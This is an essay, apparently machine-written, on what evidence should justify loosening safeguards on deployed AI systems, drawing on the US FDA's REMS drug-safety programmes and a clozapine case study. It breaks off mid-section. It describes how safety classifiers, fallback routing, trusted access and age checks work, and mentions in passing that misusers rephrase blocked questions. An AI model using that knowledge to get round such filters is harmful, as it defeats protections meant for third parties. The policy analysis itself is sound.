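# What evidence should justify relaxing a safeguard on a deployed AI system

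## Safeguards on AI systems, and the drug programmes they can be compared with

Companies that offer AI systems to the public restrict what those systems will do. For example, a chatbot will not explain how to culture anthrax, and a shopping agent will not pay until its owner confirms the order. Developers sometimes loosen these restrictions after release because the restrictions get in the way of legitimate work, the danger looks smaller than it once did, or a competitor manages without them. Before a restriction is loosened, someone has to say what evidence would be enough to justify the change.

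When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests had indicated that the model could give a would-be weapon-maker significant uplift, meaning help beyond what existing tools could provide. In the launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. Two months later, it let far more everyday health and classroom questions through.

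Drug regulators in the United States have been deciding whether to relax safeguards on drugs since 2007, under a law for medicines that are both useful and dangerous. The comparison with AI is imperfect, but it is useful because the regulators have had to put their reasons in writing, which AI developers mostly have not had to do.

### What counts as a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a deployed AI system will do, or for whom, to prevent harm. A price plan that cuts off heavy users is not a safeguard, because its purpose is financial. A warning printed under an answer is not one either, because the user still gets the answer. The safeguards in use fall into roughly six kinds, and large systems usually combine several.

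Trained refusals are a safeguard built into the model itself. During training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and it learns to decline harmful requests, such as one for a pipe-bomb recipe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, treats these refusals as the first line of defence but not robust enough to prevent all misuse.

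Developers therefore pair the model with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block the ones they score as harmful. For example, a classifier might block a student's question about how a virus enters a cell before the main model can answer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents one such classifier, lists allowing, logging, routing and escalating a request as alternatives to blocking. Anthropic uses routing, which it calls "fallback", to have a less capable model answer in place of the one the user chose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers on some Claude models also check files, web results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

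Age checks make a model's limits depend on the user's age. In October 2026 OpenAI said it would limit ChatGPT's answers about weapons for people it classifies as teenagers. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reported that the limits apply even to a question that "appears harmless". A fifteen-year-old who asks how to load a hunting rifle may get less practical detail than a parent would. Access controls also depend on who is asking, but they give approved users answers that other users cannot get. For example, a vaccine researcher proves where she works and gets a version of the model that answers laboratory questions.

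The remaining two kinds matter most for systems that act as well as talk. A usage limit caps how much a system will do in a given time. For example, an email assistant might be limited to fifty messages an hour so that a thief with a stolen password cannot use it for mass fraud. A human approval requirement makes the system wait for a person's permission before it acts, as the shopping agent does before it pays.

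Where a safeguard sits affects how easily a developer can change it. Changing a refusal that was trained into a model generally requires more training. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for protecting small language models, keeps its moderation rules and thresholds in configuration files outside the model, so the operator can revise them without retraining. This makes it easy to correct a bad rule, but it also lets an operator weaken a safeguard in an afternoon, without releasing a new product that would draw attention to the change.

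### Two kinds of error, and who pays for them

A safeguard produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Any filter that has to judge requests from their wording will produce both. *HaloGuard 1.0* traces much over-refusal to boundary cases, the harmless requests that look most like harmful ones. Biology has many such cases. Anthropic's example is live vaccines, which scientists cannot make without growing the pathogen the vaccine is meant to stop.

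Suppose that users send a million biology questions, 100 of them from people who mean harm, and that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of those 100 and 1 per cent of the rest. It lets one harmful question through and blocks about 10,000 innocent ones. The developer can make the classifier more lenient, so that it blocks fewer innocent questions but lets more harmful ones through, or stricter, which does the reverse. The developer needs a better classifier to reduce both errors at once.

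Some blocks that users would consider false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of requests that its classifier blocks even though they are very likely benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

A false positive first harms the person asking, such as a patient trying to understand a lab result or a nurse checking a dose, who gets a weaker answer or none. It can also harm patients waiting for a treatment, if the blocked user is a drug researcher, and the developer, which loses business. A false negative in biology would mostly hurt people who have never used the system. The people who would gain from a looser filter and the people who would suffer if it failed are therefore largely separate groups, and only the first group has reason to complain to the developer. Age checks are different, because the user is often the person at risk.

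Blocking requests is only one way to trade one error against the other. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in South-East Asian languages, compared several ways of using the same kind of filter. Refusing every flagged request made answers safer but significantly reduced how often users got a response. Letting the model answer under a cautionary instruction, and rewriting harmful output afterwards, gave the best overall results. A developer under pressure to drop a block may therefore be able to replace it with a milder measure.

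### Four ways of relaxing

Relaxing a safeguard means narrowing, weakening or removing one already in force, or exempting users from it. Announcements tend not to distinguish between these, and the phrase "fewer false positives" can describe at least three different changes.

A developer can correct a safeguard's errors without changing what it is meant to block. Anthropic presented its August update as this kind of correction. It rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, but continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. A developer can gather evidence for such a change by running the old and new filters on the same requests and comparing the results. But the update also reduced the safety margin, which existed to catch requests that the classifier might otherwise misjudge. A correction can therefore let more harmful requests through even when the written policy has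 not changed, and the developer has to test for that separately.

Changing what a safeguard is meant to block is different from making it more accurate. If Anthropic decided to answer toxicology questions from everybody, no gain in the classifier's accuracy would justify the decision, because the filter had been blocking those questions correctly under the old policy. The argument would have to address what harm a malicious person could do with the answers, and how much of it they could already do without them.

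The third way to relax a safeguard is to exempt some users and keep it for the rest, which developers call trusted access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives professionals in the field more permissive biology safeguards. The evidence has to concern the verification check as much as the model, including whether an impostor can pass the check and what happens when someone steals a verified account. Anthropic also says that it uses "account trust signals" in its efforts to block fewer legitimate requests, so the distinction between correcting errors and exempting people is rather unclear.

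Last, a developer can remove the measure altogether, for instance by letting the shopping agent pay without asking. Any remaining protection then comes from the other safeguards, which the developer may never have tested without the one removed.

### Boxed warnings, Medication Guides and the REMS

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In *REMS* (2019), a guidance document for drug companies, the agency counts a drug as safe if its likely benefits outweigh its likely harms, so an approved drug can still cause harm. The agency also says there that ordinary measures, such as the prescribing information, are enough to manage the risk for most drugs.

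Two stronger measures still work by informing people, leaving doctors free to prescribe the drug and patients free to take it. A boxed warning is a framed passage in the prescribing information, used mainly for dangers that may lead to death or serious injury. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) ordinarily requires clinical data for one, though serious harm in animals can suffice where no clinical data exist. A Medication Guide is a leaflet given to the patient with the medicine. According to FDA's *Patient Labeling Resources*, the agency requires one when the leaflet could help prevent a serious reaction, when the risk might change a patient's mind about taking the drug, or when the drug's effectiveness depends on the patient following the directions closely.

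A REMS, or Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, is a safety programme that the FDA can require a manufacturer to run for a risky drug, in addition to the label. Some programmes consist of little more than a Medication Guide or letters to doctors. The strictest restrict who gets the drug and how, through "elements to assure safe use" (ETASU). The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section allows six such elements: special training or certification for prescribers, certification for pharmacies, dispensing only in certain settings such as hospitals, proof of a safe-use condition such as a laboratory result, monitoring of each patient, and enrolment of each patient in a registry.

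FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* gives examples. Patients with multiple sclerosis can receive Lemtrada only in hospitals or infusion centres, because the infusion can cause life-threatening reactions. For a drug that causes birth defects, the pharmacy may dispense only one month's supply at a time and refill it only after a negative pregnancy test. Several of these measures have rough counterparts among AI safeguards.

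| Drug measure | Nearest AI measure | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certified prescriber | Trusted access | A prescriber stands between the drug and the patient; a verified AI user usually receives the answers directly |
| Test result before dispensing | Age check | A laboratory measures something in the patient; an age check may rest on an estimate |
| One-month supply | Usage limit | A patient uses up the tablets; an AI user can keep an answer and copy it |
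| Boxed warning or Medication Guide | On-screen notice | Neither one blocks anything, so the notice is not a safeguard |

Nothing on the ETASU list resembles a safety classifier that inspects each request for its purpose. The larger difference is that AI misuse involves an opponent who can adapt to the safeguard. Someone trying to build a weapon can rephrase a blocked question. Most REMS guard against a medicine's effects, such as liver damage, on patients who take it as directed, and those effects don't adapt. The drug statute also counts overdose and abuse as harms, so the contrast is not absolute.

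### Why Congress created the REMS

Before 2007 the FDA had weak powers over drugs already on sale. It could ask a company to change a label but could not order the change. If the company refused, the agency had to go to court, which could take months or years. Winning might mean seizing the product, and a bill summary issued with *Statement by Senator Edward M. Kennedy on Drug Safety* (Kennedy, 2006) pointed out that this could take the medicine away from the patients who needed it. About 30 drugs already had restrictions on distribution and use, under plans known as RiskMAPs.

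Then came a series of public failures, the best known involving the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after evidence that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. In the Senate debate of 1 May 2007, Senator Jack Reed said that the FDA had few options beyond the "nuclear option" of pulling a drug from the market (Congressional Record, 2007). He said the agency would understandably hesitate to do this, leaving patients at risk in the meantime, but that acting too early could deny people the only treatment that worked for them. Reed wanted the FDA to have powers short of withdrawal.

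Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments on 20 September 2007. The law firm Ropes & Gray called them the largest overhaul of the FDA's safety authority since 1962 (*Congress Passes Food and Drug Administration Amendments of 2007*, 2007). The amendments tightened control over drug companies but were also meant to preserve patients' access to drugs. The heading of the section on elements to assure safe use (ETASU) refers to safe access to drugs "that would otherwise be unavailable", and the FDA may impose these elements only on an effective drug that it could not otherwise approve or would otherwise withdraw. The elements must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access", particularly for people who are seriously ill or live far from care.

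Anthropic gave a similar reason for its broad biology filter. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. In both cases the restriction was a condition of release, so a proposal to lift it means reconsidering part of the original release decision.

Congress expected some restrictions to be lifted. The 2006 bill summary said that a company could propose changes to its programme, which "may include reductions". The final law lets a company propose removing any element if it gives an adequate rationale. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a handbook for regulatory professionals, describes this flexibility as a main strength of the system, because the FDA no longer has to choose between allowing unrestricted sale of a drug and allowing none.

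### How relaxing differs from first release

A developer deciding whether to release a system has to rely on forecasts from tests of what the model can do and from testers' attempts to get past its filters. By the time anyone proposes relaxing a safeguard, the developer has the advantage of months of real requests to examine, along with complaints and any known incidents. Similarly, FDA (2008) told consumers that some safety problems appear only after a drug has reached a broader population, however rigorous the review beforehand.

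But that record comes from a period when the safeguard was on, so it is much better evidence of how often the safeguard blocks harmless requests than of how much harm it prevents. Reviewers can read a sample of blocked requests and estimate how many were harmless, but they cannot observe what the senders of the harmful ones would have done with an answer, or identify people who never asked because they expected a refusal. A low incident count is also ambiguous, because a harmless model and an effective filter would both produce it. The same problem arises with a proposal to stop requiring a negative pregnancy test before pharmacies dispense a drug, because the drug's safety record comes from patients who took the test.

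## How US law allows a drug safeguard to be changed or removed

Section 505-1 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 355-1) governs a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) from when the FDA requires it until the FDA releases the company from it. The statute gives these powers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, but the FDA exercises them. Loosening a safeguard largely reopens the decision to impose it, so this section starts with the findings the FDA had to make to require the REMS.

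### What the FDA must find before it imposes a safeguard

The FDA may require a REMS only if it determines that one is necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The officials who decide this must rank at least as high as those who approve drugs. They must consider six factors: how many people are likely to use the drug, how serious the disease is, how much benefit to expect, how long treatment lasts, how serious the known or potential side effects are, and whether the drug is a new molecular entity (roughly, whether its active ingredient is new). When they assess side effects, they must also consider how often the same events occur anyway among likely users. For example, if patients with a certain disease often have strokes, the drug may not have caused a few strokes among the people taking it.

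No single factor is decisive, and the weight of each varies from drug to drug, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), the Federal Register notice that announced the FDA's guidance. The factors also influence which elements the agency chooses. Some factors change over time. For example, the number of users may grow tenfold, or years of reports may show that a feared side effect is rarer than the early trials suggested.

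The FDA needs new safety information before it can require a REMS for a drug already on sale without one. The definition of new safety information is broad enough to include a new analysis of old data and, for a drug that already has a REMS, new evidence about how well the programme works.

The FDA must meet a higher standard to impose ETASU, the strictest elements. It may require them only for a drug that it would otherwise keep off the market, and they must address a specific serious risk listed in the drug's labelling. If the agency first approved the drug without ETASU, it must also find that milder measures would not be enough. It therefore cannot require every prescriber to be specially certified merely because that would make an acceptable drug somewhat safer.

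Even when an element is necessary, it must be proportionate to the listed risk and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug. In 2018 Congress added people with functional limitations to the groups whose access the FDA must particularly consider. Where practicable, the elements must also match those for drugs with similar risks and fit the systems that pharmacies already use. Within 30 days of imposing an element, the FDA must publicly explain how that element will reduce the risk. Years later, a reviewer can use the explanation to check, for example, whether a required blood test still detects the problem it was meant to detect.

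### The scheduled assessments

For every new drug with a REMS, the company must send the FDA an assessment by 18 months after the programme is approved, another by three years and a third in the seventh year. The programme itself may require more. The company must usually submit another assessment when it seeks approval for a new use of the drug. The FDA can also require one when it needs to judge whether the programme should change.

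After the first three years, the FDA may end the assessments if it determines that the drug's serious risks are well enough understood and managed. Pharmacies and patients must still follow the programme, but the company no longer has to produce regular evidence on whether it is still needed.

In each assessment, the company must report how far the programme and its individual elements are meeting each of the programme's goals, or whether the goal or any element should change. Assessing each element matters because a programme can reach its goal even if one element contributes nothing. Suppose a drug causes birth defects and its REMS combines counselling, pregnancy tests and a patient survey. If almost no patients become pregnant during treatment, the programme as a whole looks successful, but that result alone gives no reason to keep the survey.

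The statute does not prescribe assessment methods. According to the FDA's staff manual, *Review of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Reports* (2024), the information the agency may require includes figures on how the drug is used, safety surveillance data and surveys of what people know about the risk. Such information can show that a programme is running as designed, but it is harder to show that the programme reduces harm. The FDA has been trying to get companies to plan their measurements earlier. Its draft guidance describes how a programme's goals and design affect the choice of measurements and data sources. A later draft, announced in the Federal Register's *REMS Logic Model* (2024), offers a framework for linking the design to the assessment.

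FDA staff normally have 180 days to review an assessment. They conclude that the programme is meeting its goals, partly meeting them or not meeting them, or that they cannot tell. The FDA manual also provides for a meeting where staff from several offices discuss whether the REMS is "still necessary" to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They also discuss whether the programme may need modification and whether an outside advisory committee should look at the findings.

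If the draft review finds that a programme is meeting its goals and raises no concerns, and the wider team agrees, staff cancel the meeting. The discussion of necessity is therefore most likely to be skipped for programmes that work smoothly, though some of those may be ready to end. Reviewers can still recommend a change in writing, but the procedure does not require them to debate whether the programme is still needed.

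When an assessment contains too little information to judge the safeguard, the FDA may require the company to submit a new assessment plan with better measurements. The company's failure to collect useful data does not settle whether the safeguard should be changed or removed.

### Who may propose a change, and with what reasons

A company may propose adding, modifying or removing any goal or element of its REMS at any time. The FDA may also require the company to propose a change within 120 days or another reasonable period. It can do so to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, to reduce the burden on the health care system, or to accommodate a generic manufacturer that runs a different but comparable programme. According to FDA's *SOPP 8417* (2025), a procedure for staff who handle vaccines and other biological products, the agency gained the power in 2012 to order a change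 simply because a programme is too burdensome.

The FDA used its power in November 2026 for thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, three drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. All three can cause severe birth defects. The agency told the manufacturers to let some patients take pregnancy tests at home if their doctor agrees, and to drop certain patient surveys, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026). It did not change how often patients must be tested, and pharmacies still need a confirmed negative result before they dispense the drug. The FDA copied the new terms from those it had set in August for iberdomide, a newer drug of the same type. The old rules stay in force until the agency approves the manufacturers' proposals.

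Section 505-1 gives patients, doctors and pharmacists no right to file their own proposals. The FDA must seek their views through an advisory committee and periodically ("at least annually" until 2016) evaluate whether the ETASU for one or more drugs are safe and not too burdensome. Outsiders can also apply political pressure. In 2025, a letter from 22 state attorneys general led the health secretary and the FDA commissioner to announce a study of the REMS for the abortion drug mifepristone (Ramachandran and Morten, 2026, *Politics, Science, and the Future of FDA Drug Regulation*).

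The statute does not define the "adequate rationale" that a company must supply with its proposal. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Modifications and Revisions* (2020) suggests explaining why the change is necessary, how it would affect the programme's handling of the serious risk, and how it would affect patients' access or the burden on the health care system, along with any other appropriate evidence. The company can cite an assessment from the previous 18 months if the data in it support the change. It needs no rationale if it proposes exactly what the FDA has ordered, because the agency has already formed its own view.

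Before 2012, a company had to submit an assessment with any proposed modification to a REMS. Gaffney (2015) reported in *FDA Explains how Companies can Modify a Drug Safety Assurance Plan* that, under draft guidance from 2009, changes also needed the FDA's approval before they took effect, which could take months. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 required companies to submit an adequate rationale instead of an assessment, and required the FDA to process small changes faster.

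Since the reform, a company no longer has to assess a whole programme to make a minor change, such as to a telephone line's opening hours. It can also propose removing an important element without new measurements of its effect. The FDA can still refuse the proposal or demand an assessment, and a company seeking a new use for the drug must normally submit an assessment anyway. But the quality of the evidence now depends more on what the FDA asks for in each case.

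### Three classes of change

The 2012 law required the FDA to sort changes by importance. The agency's guidance sorts them by how much they affect the information about the risk, the safe use of the drug, or what people have to do under the programme.

| Class | Effect | Examples | When the company may act | Time for the FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | None; editorial only | Correcting a misspelling; updating the company's address | Once the FDA has received it | No decision needed |
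| Minor modification | Limited | Changing call-centre hours; adding online enrolment to a paper system | 30 days after the FDA receives it, though the change is not final until approval | 60 days |
| Major modification | Substantial | Removing an element; changing how often patients have laboratory tests; ending the REMS | Only after approval | 180 days |

Changes to the same form can be minor or major. Letting doctors enrol online as well as on paper is minor if the certification requirements stay the same. Deleting the line in which the doctor confirms that she understands the drug's serious risk is major, even though it may take less work. Changing the number or frequency of assessments is also major, so a company needs the FDA's approval before it can collect less evidence about its programme.

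The same classes apply whether a change loosens or tightens a safeguard. Adding or removing an element is a major modification and must wait for approval. This protects patients from badly designed restrictions and hasty removals, but it can delay a useful precaution. The FDA has a shorter limit of 60 days for major modifications that copy newly approved safety warnings into a company's REMS materials.

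The company chooses the class when it files, and the FDA intends to tell the company within 14 days if that choice is wrong. If a submission combines major and minor changes, the longest review period applies to all of them.

For every change, the guidance also recommends a history of the REMS since its first approval, in a table that lists all approved and pending changes with their dates, a summary of each and the materials it affected. Reviewers can use the table to notice when small changes have added up to a large one. For example, a company might simplify a form one year, shorten the training the next and then relax how pharmacies check enrolment, and each step would look modest compared with the one before.

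The public sees part of this record. The FDA must publish a letter describing its action on each proposal, and it aims to post the modified REMS within three days of approval. But the agency's website does not include the company's supporting document, which explains the reasoning behind the programme's design and assessment, so the reasons for a change are harder for outsiders to find than the change itself.

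The procedure for biological products adds internal checks. Before the FDA removes an element or a whole REMS, its staff must write a separate memorandum and obtain the agreement of a centre-wide safety group. The agency's lawyers must also clear any decision to end a REMS that contains ETASU. When the FDA ends a REMS, it issues a public safety communication to inform doctors of the change.

The FDA sometimes removes a REMS completely. In each of two early years it removed more than it imposed, according to Pink Sheet's *Declaring Victory*, partly because it had stopped treating every mandatory Medication Guide as a reason for a REMS.

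### The burden of proof

"Burden of proof" can mean the duty to present reasons and evidence, or the risk of losing if the evidence is still unclear after everyone has seen it. Section 505-1 requires a company that wants a change to give reasons, but it sets no standard for how convincing those reasons must be. It specifies no minimum number of patients, no required type of study and no maximum acceptable increase in harm.

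The statute also contains no separate test for removal. The natural reading is that the original question applies again, whether the programme is necessary to ensure that benefits outweigh risks. That question is on the FDA reviewers' list. It is more clear-cut for ETASU, because the test for imposing them was stricter. If the FDA would now allow the drug to stay on sale without a given element, it is hard to see what legal ground remains for requiring that element.

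The company therefore does not have to prove that the drug is harmless without the safeguard. Nor can the FDA justify leaving the safeguard unchanged just because the company's application was poor. The FDA can change the programme itself and has a continuing duty to ensure that ETASU are proportionate to the risk.

Suppose a company wants to drop the monthly pregnancy test for a drug that causes birth defects. It reports that 20,000 women took the drug over five years with no known pregnancies, and that one patient in ten missed doses because she could not get to a clinic. The missed doses are good evidence that the requirement burdens patients, but they do not show that the test is unnecessary, and the test may be part of the reason there were no known pregnancies. The FDA cannot reject the request solely because birth defects are severe. It has to consider what the test adds to contraception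 and counselling, and whether the drug's benefits would still outweigh its risks without it. If the evidence supports only the claim that going to a clinic for the test adds nothing, it justifies allowing home testing but not dropping the test. The FDA's November 2026 order made a change of roughly that size.

The procedure favours keeping the safeguard while the FDA decides. If the agency misses its deadline, the existing REMS stays in effect, and a major change cannot start without approval. A company that disagrees can ask for a review by the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of scientists and health care practitioners who work for the federal government. FDA employees who reviewed the drug may not sit on the board when it hears the dispute. The board can consider particular elements of a REMS but not the FDA's decision that the drug needs one, and its recommendation does not bind the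 agency. If the FDA fails to act after the board's review, the REMS stays in effect.

The safeguard stays in place while the dispute lasts, but the delay is not evidence that it works, and neither side wins the argument by default. Meanwhile, patients keep travelling to clinics and pharmacies keep checking forms, possibly for nothing. In principle the FDA can break the deadlock by ordering better measurements, but in practice a programme whose value nobody can establish may continue for years.

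A manufacturer may not want the restrictions on its drug removed. The maker of a brand-name drug can sometimes use a restricted distribution system to hold off competitors, and section 505-1 expressly forbids using ETASU to block or delay approval of a generic version. If every removal had to be proposed by the manufacturer, some unnecessary restrictions would stay in place, which is a good reason for the FDA to have the power to start the process itself. AI developers more often gain customers by loosening a safeguard, so the more likely mistake with AI is removing one too early.

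Drug companies have complained about the lack of a clearer standard. During negotiations over the fees they pay the FDA, they asked for a more systematic way to review REMS and end them where appropriate, RAPS reported. The agency agreed to produce draft guidance by 31 March 2026 on the content of assessment reports, including the type of data that can support eliminating a REMS (Ramanadham, 2022, *A PDUFA VII Preview*). The FDA's list of planned guidance includes a revised draft on planning and reporting assessments.

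So 15 years after Congress created the REMS, the agency was still promising to explain in general terms what evidence would justify ending one. It had some reason to be cautious, because the blood tests once required for the antipsychotic clozapine and the pregnancy tests for thalidomide guard against such different harms that a single list of required studies might fit neither. But a company planning a study needs some idea of which results would count, and case-by-case judgement gives it little help.

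### Programmes older than seven years

A REMS should have been through at least three assessments by its seventh year, but FDA reviewers still cannot always tell whether it is meeting its goals. Da Silva Macarenco and Toyserkani (2023), in *Have REMS Programs Reached Stable State 7 Years Post-Approval?*, examined the reviewers' conclusions about the 26 REMS that were at least seven years old, out of 60 active in September 2022. The reviewers found that eight were meeting their goals, four were partly meeting them and four were not. They could not tell for another eight, and two were still under review.

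Seven of the eight successful programmes had been meeting their goals since their first-year assessment. But 13 of the 26 programmes had gone through major modifications after the seven-year mark, and four of those modifications were to programmes already meeting their goals. Da Silva Macarenco and Toyserkani concluded that most of the programmes had not reached a stable state, though they thought continued changes were to be expected as the health care system changed.

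The sample includes only programmes that were still active, so it omits any REMS that the FDA had already removed, and those may well have been the easiest to judge. The results also don't directly show whether a programme is necessary. A programme that meets its goals may be preventing harm or may have become redundant, and one that misses them may need to be strengthened, redesigned or scrapped. The eight programmes that reviewers could not classify are perhaps the most troubling, because they had been imposing duties on doctors and patients for at least seven years. A fixed timetable ensures that a company reports, but the report may not answer the main question.

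### How Europe ends similar measures

In the European Union, an application to sell a new medicine must include a risk management plan. Precautions beyond the ordinary label, leaflet, pack size and prescription rules are called additional risk minimisation measures, and they include educational material for doctors, controlled-access schemes and programmes to prevent pregnancy during treatment. EU law requires the company to monitor the results of these measures, but it has no general equivalent of the US assessments at 18 months, at three years and in the seventh year. The company updates the plan when regulators ask, or when new information or an important milestone, such as the end of a safety study, makes an update necessary.

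The European Medicines Agency's guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices are more explicit than section 505-1 about one ground for removing a measure. A company can propose taking a risk off the plan's list of safety concerns once regulators understand it fully and doctors manage it appropriately, for example when the recommended precautions have become part of standard clinical practice. If every specialist already orders a certain blood test, a programme to enforce the test may add nothing, but regulators need some evidence that doctors will keep ordering it after the programme ends. The company still has to persuade the regulators, and it needs their approval before it drops a measure that is a condition of the medicine's authorisation.

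## Clozapine: the evidence that ended mandatory reporting of blood tests

European regulators may let a company drop a precaution once doctors take it routinely. The FDA relied on similar reasoning in June 2025, when it ended the safety programme (REMS) for the antipsychotic clozapine. Officially, the programme had barred pharmacies from dispensing the drug unless a doctor had reported a recent blood count. The FDA published an unusually full account of its evidence, including findings that did not support its decision.

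### The drug and the blood test

Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for the fifth to a third of people with schizophrenia whose illness other drugs have failed to control. In the trial that supported approval, 30 per cent of these patients responded to clozapine within six weeks, against 4 per cent on an older drug, according to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. Clozapine also reduces suicidal behaviour. In a two-year trial of 956 high-risk patients, 24 per cent of those on clozapine made a serious suicide attempt or were hospitalised because one seemed imminent, against 32 per cent on olanzapine, a common alternative.

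But clozapine can also reduce the number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors call a count below 500 per microlitre of blood severe neutropenia, and a patient who has it may die of an infection. In 1975, six months after clozapine's launch in Finland, 17 patients developed severe neutropenia and eight died (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*). Several countries withdrew the drug.

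The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on the condition that patients have a white-cell count every week for as long as they took it. Pharmacies could not supply the drug without the test. In American trials before approval, 15 of 1,743 patients had developed severe neutropenia, from which the company estimated a risk of 1.3 per cent in the first year. Of 112 cases known worldwide by the end of 1986, 35 per cent were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly testing in place, about 3 per cent of 585 cases had been fatal.

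A blood test lets a doctor stop clozapine while the neutrophil count is still falling, though it does not prevent neutropenia. Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because regular tests also find cases that would have cleared up unnoticed. Still, the improvement is very large, and FDA staff concluded that testing had saved lives.

### A rule the FDA never fully enforced

The FDA relaxed the testing schedule twice. In 1997 the manufacturer, Novartis, submitted data on 96,821 patients. Severe neutropenia peaked in the third month of treatment at 29 cases per 1,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one person treated for one year). After three and a half years the rate was 0.2, still about 100 times that of the general population. Novartis projected that ending all tests after six months would lead to 3.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years. It pointed out that two other drugs caused neutropenia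 at similar or higher rates but did not require testing. The FDA's advisers recommended making tests optional after the first year, but the agency kept them mandatory. From 1998 it allowed tests every two weeks after six months of treatment, and from 2005 every four weeks after a year.

Generic versions of clozapine came with their own registries, and by 2008 there were six. In September 2015 the FDA replaced them with a single shared REMS, which required doctors and pharmacies to complete training and become certified. Doctors also had to enrol each patient and report their blood counts, and pharmacies had to obtain an authorisation every time they dispensed the drug.

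The manufacturers had 90 days to move about 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patient records into the new system. The website malfunctioned, callers waited a long time for help, and many patients could not get their medicine. Interrupting treatment is dangerous, because psychosis can return quickly and the patient has to restart on a lower dose. In November 2015 the FDA stopped enforcing the requirements.

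The FDA never managed to enforce all of the programme's requirements. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52 per cent of patients would be refused clozapine if the system required an up-to-date blood count. Some of those patients had probably had the test, but nobody had entered the result. The FDA enforced certification from February 2019 but still let pharmacies dispense without a current count on file. In November 2021 a change of contractor forced everyone to enrol again, access problems returned, and the FDA suspended enforcement once more. About 65 per cent of outpatients stayed in the programme anyway.

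The programme's records were also unreliable. A new form asked for cells per microlitre, but some laboratories report counts in thousands, so staff sometimes typed 8 when they meant 8,000. The number of patients recorded with severe neutropenia jumped from 176 in one reporting period to 5,467 in the next. After seven assessment reports, neither the FDA nor the manufacturers could tell how much the programme had reduced the risk.

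In September 2023 the FDA announced a full re-evaluation, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The agency examined whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether health professionals' knowledge of it had changed, and to what extent they were monitoring patients' blood.

### Whether the risk had changed

To answer the first question, FDA staff combined several kinds of evidence, some of it from Sentinel, the agency's system for analysing insurance claims and health records.

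| Source | Patients and method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | 6,488 new users, 1999–2023; blood counts and medical records | 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year; two deaths in the first course of treatment | Mostly men; still unfinished in November 2024 |
| Brigham and Women's Hospital, Boston | 16,873 new users matched with 16,873 on olanzapine; insurance claims, 2000–2022 | In the first six months, 2.2 hospital stays mainly for neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years, against 0.2 | No blood counts; misses people who died before reaching hospital |
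| Sentinel, linked blood results | 2,223 courses of treatment, 2010–2020 | Six confirmed severe cases, or 8 per 1,000 patient-years | About half the six had cancer or were having chemotherapy |
| Sentinel, medical records | 2,525 courses of treatment, 2000–2020 | 39 apparent cases, six of them open to full review; one serious infection, no deaths | Most records missing or inconclusive |
| Adverse event reports | 79 cases of neutropenia reported outside the REMS, 2017–2024 | 34 severe cases; three deaths, two possibly due to clozapine | Unknown number of unreported cases |
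| Published literature | 13 studies | Risk of about 1%, mostly under regular testing | Testing rules differed between countries |

The FDA considered the VA study the most reliable because the VA's records of blood counts were nearly complete. The researchers found 32 severe cases during patients' first continuous course of clozapine. They excluded three that they attributed to laboratory errors or cancer and four in patients who had received chemotherapy, which left 25. The rate was highest in the first three months, at about 9 cases per 1,000 patient-years, but new cases continued to appear for at least eight years.

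The FDA concluded that the risk was the same as before, even though the VA's rate of 0.4 per cent is well below the 1.3 per cent on the 1989 label. VA doctors often stopped clozapine at the first mild fall in the blood count, which would have prevented some severe cases, and VA patients are not typical of the country.

Clozapine also remained more likely than other antipsychotics to lead to severe neutropenia. In a Finnish study of 61,769 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 1.37 per cent of those on clozapine developed it, against 0.13 per cent on other drugs. In the Brigham comparison, the estimated risk of a hospital stay mainly for neutropenia was about 12 times higher on clozapine in the first six months, but there were so few cases that the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 2 to 94.

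The VA researchers found two deaths among 48 cases of severe neutropenia, or about 4 per cent, and Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Elimination of the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Clozapine* (2025) reported a death rate of up to 6 per cent from the literature review. Multiplying the VA's first-year risk by its death rate gives fewer than 2 deaths per 10,000 new patients. The same calculation with the 1989 label's figures gives about 45. But doctors were mostly checking these VA patients' blood, so the low figure is not evidence that the checks were unnecessary.

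### What doctors knew

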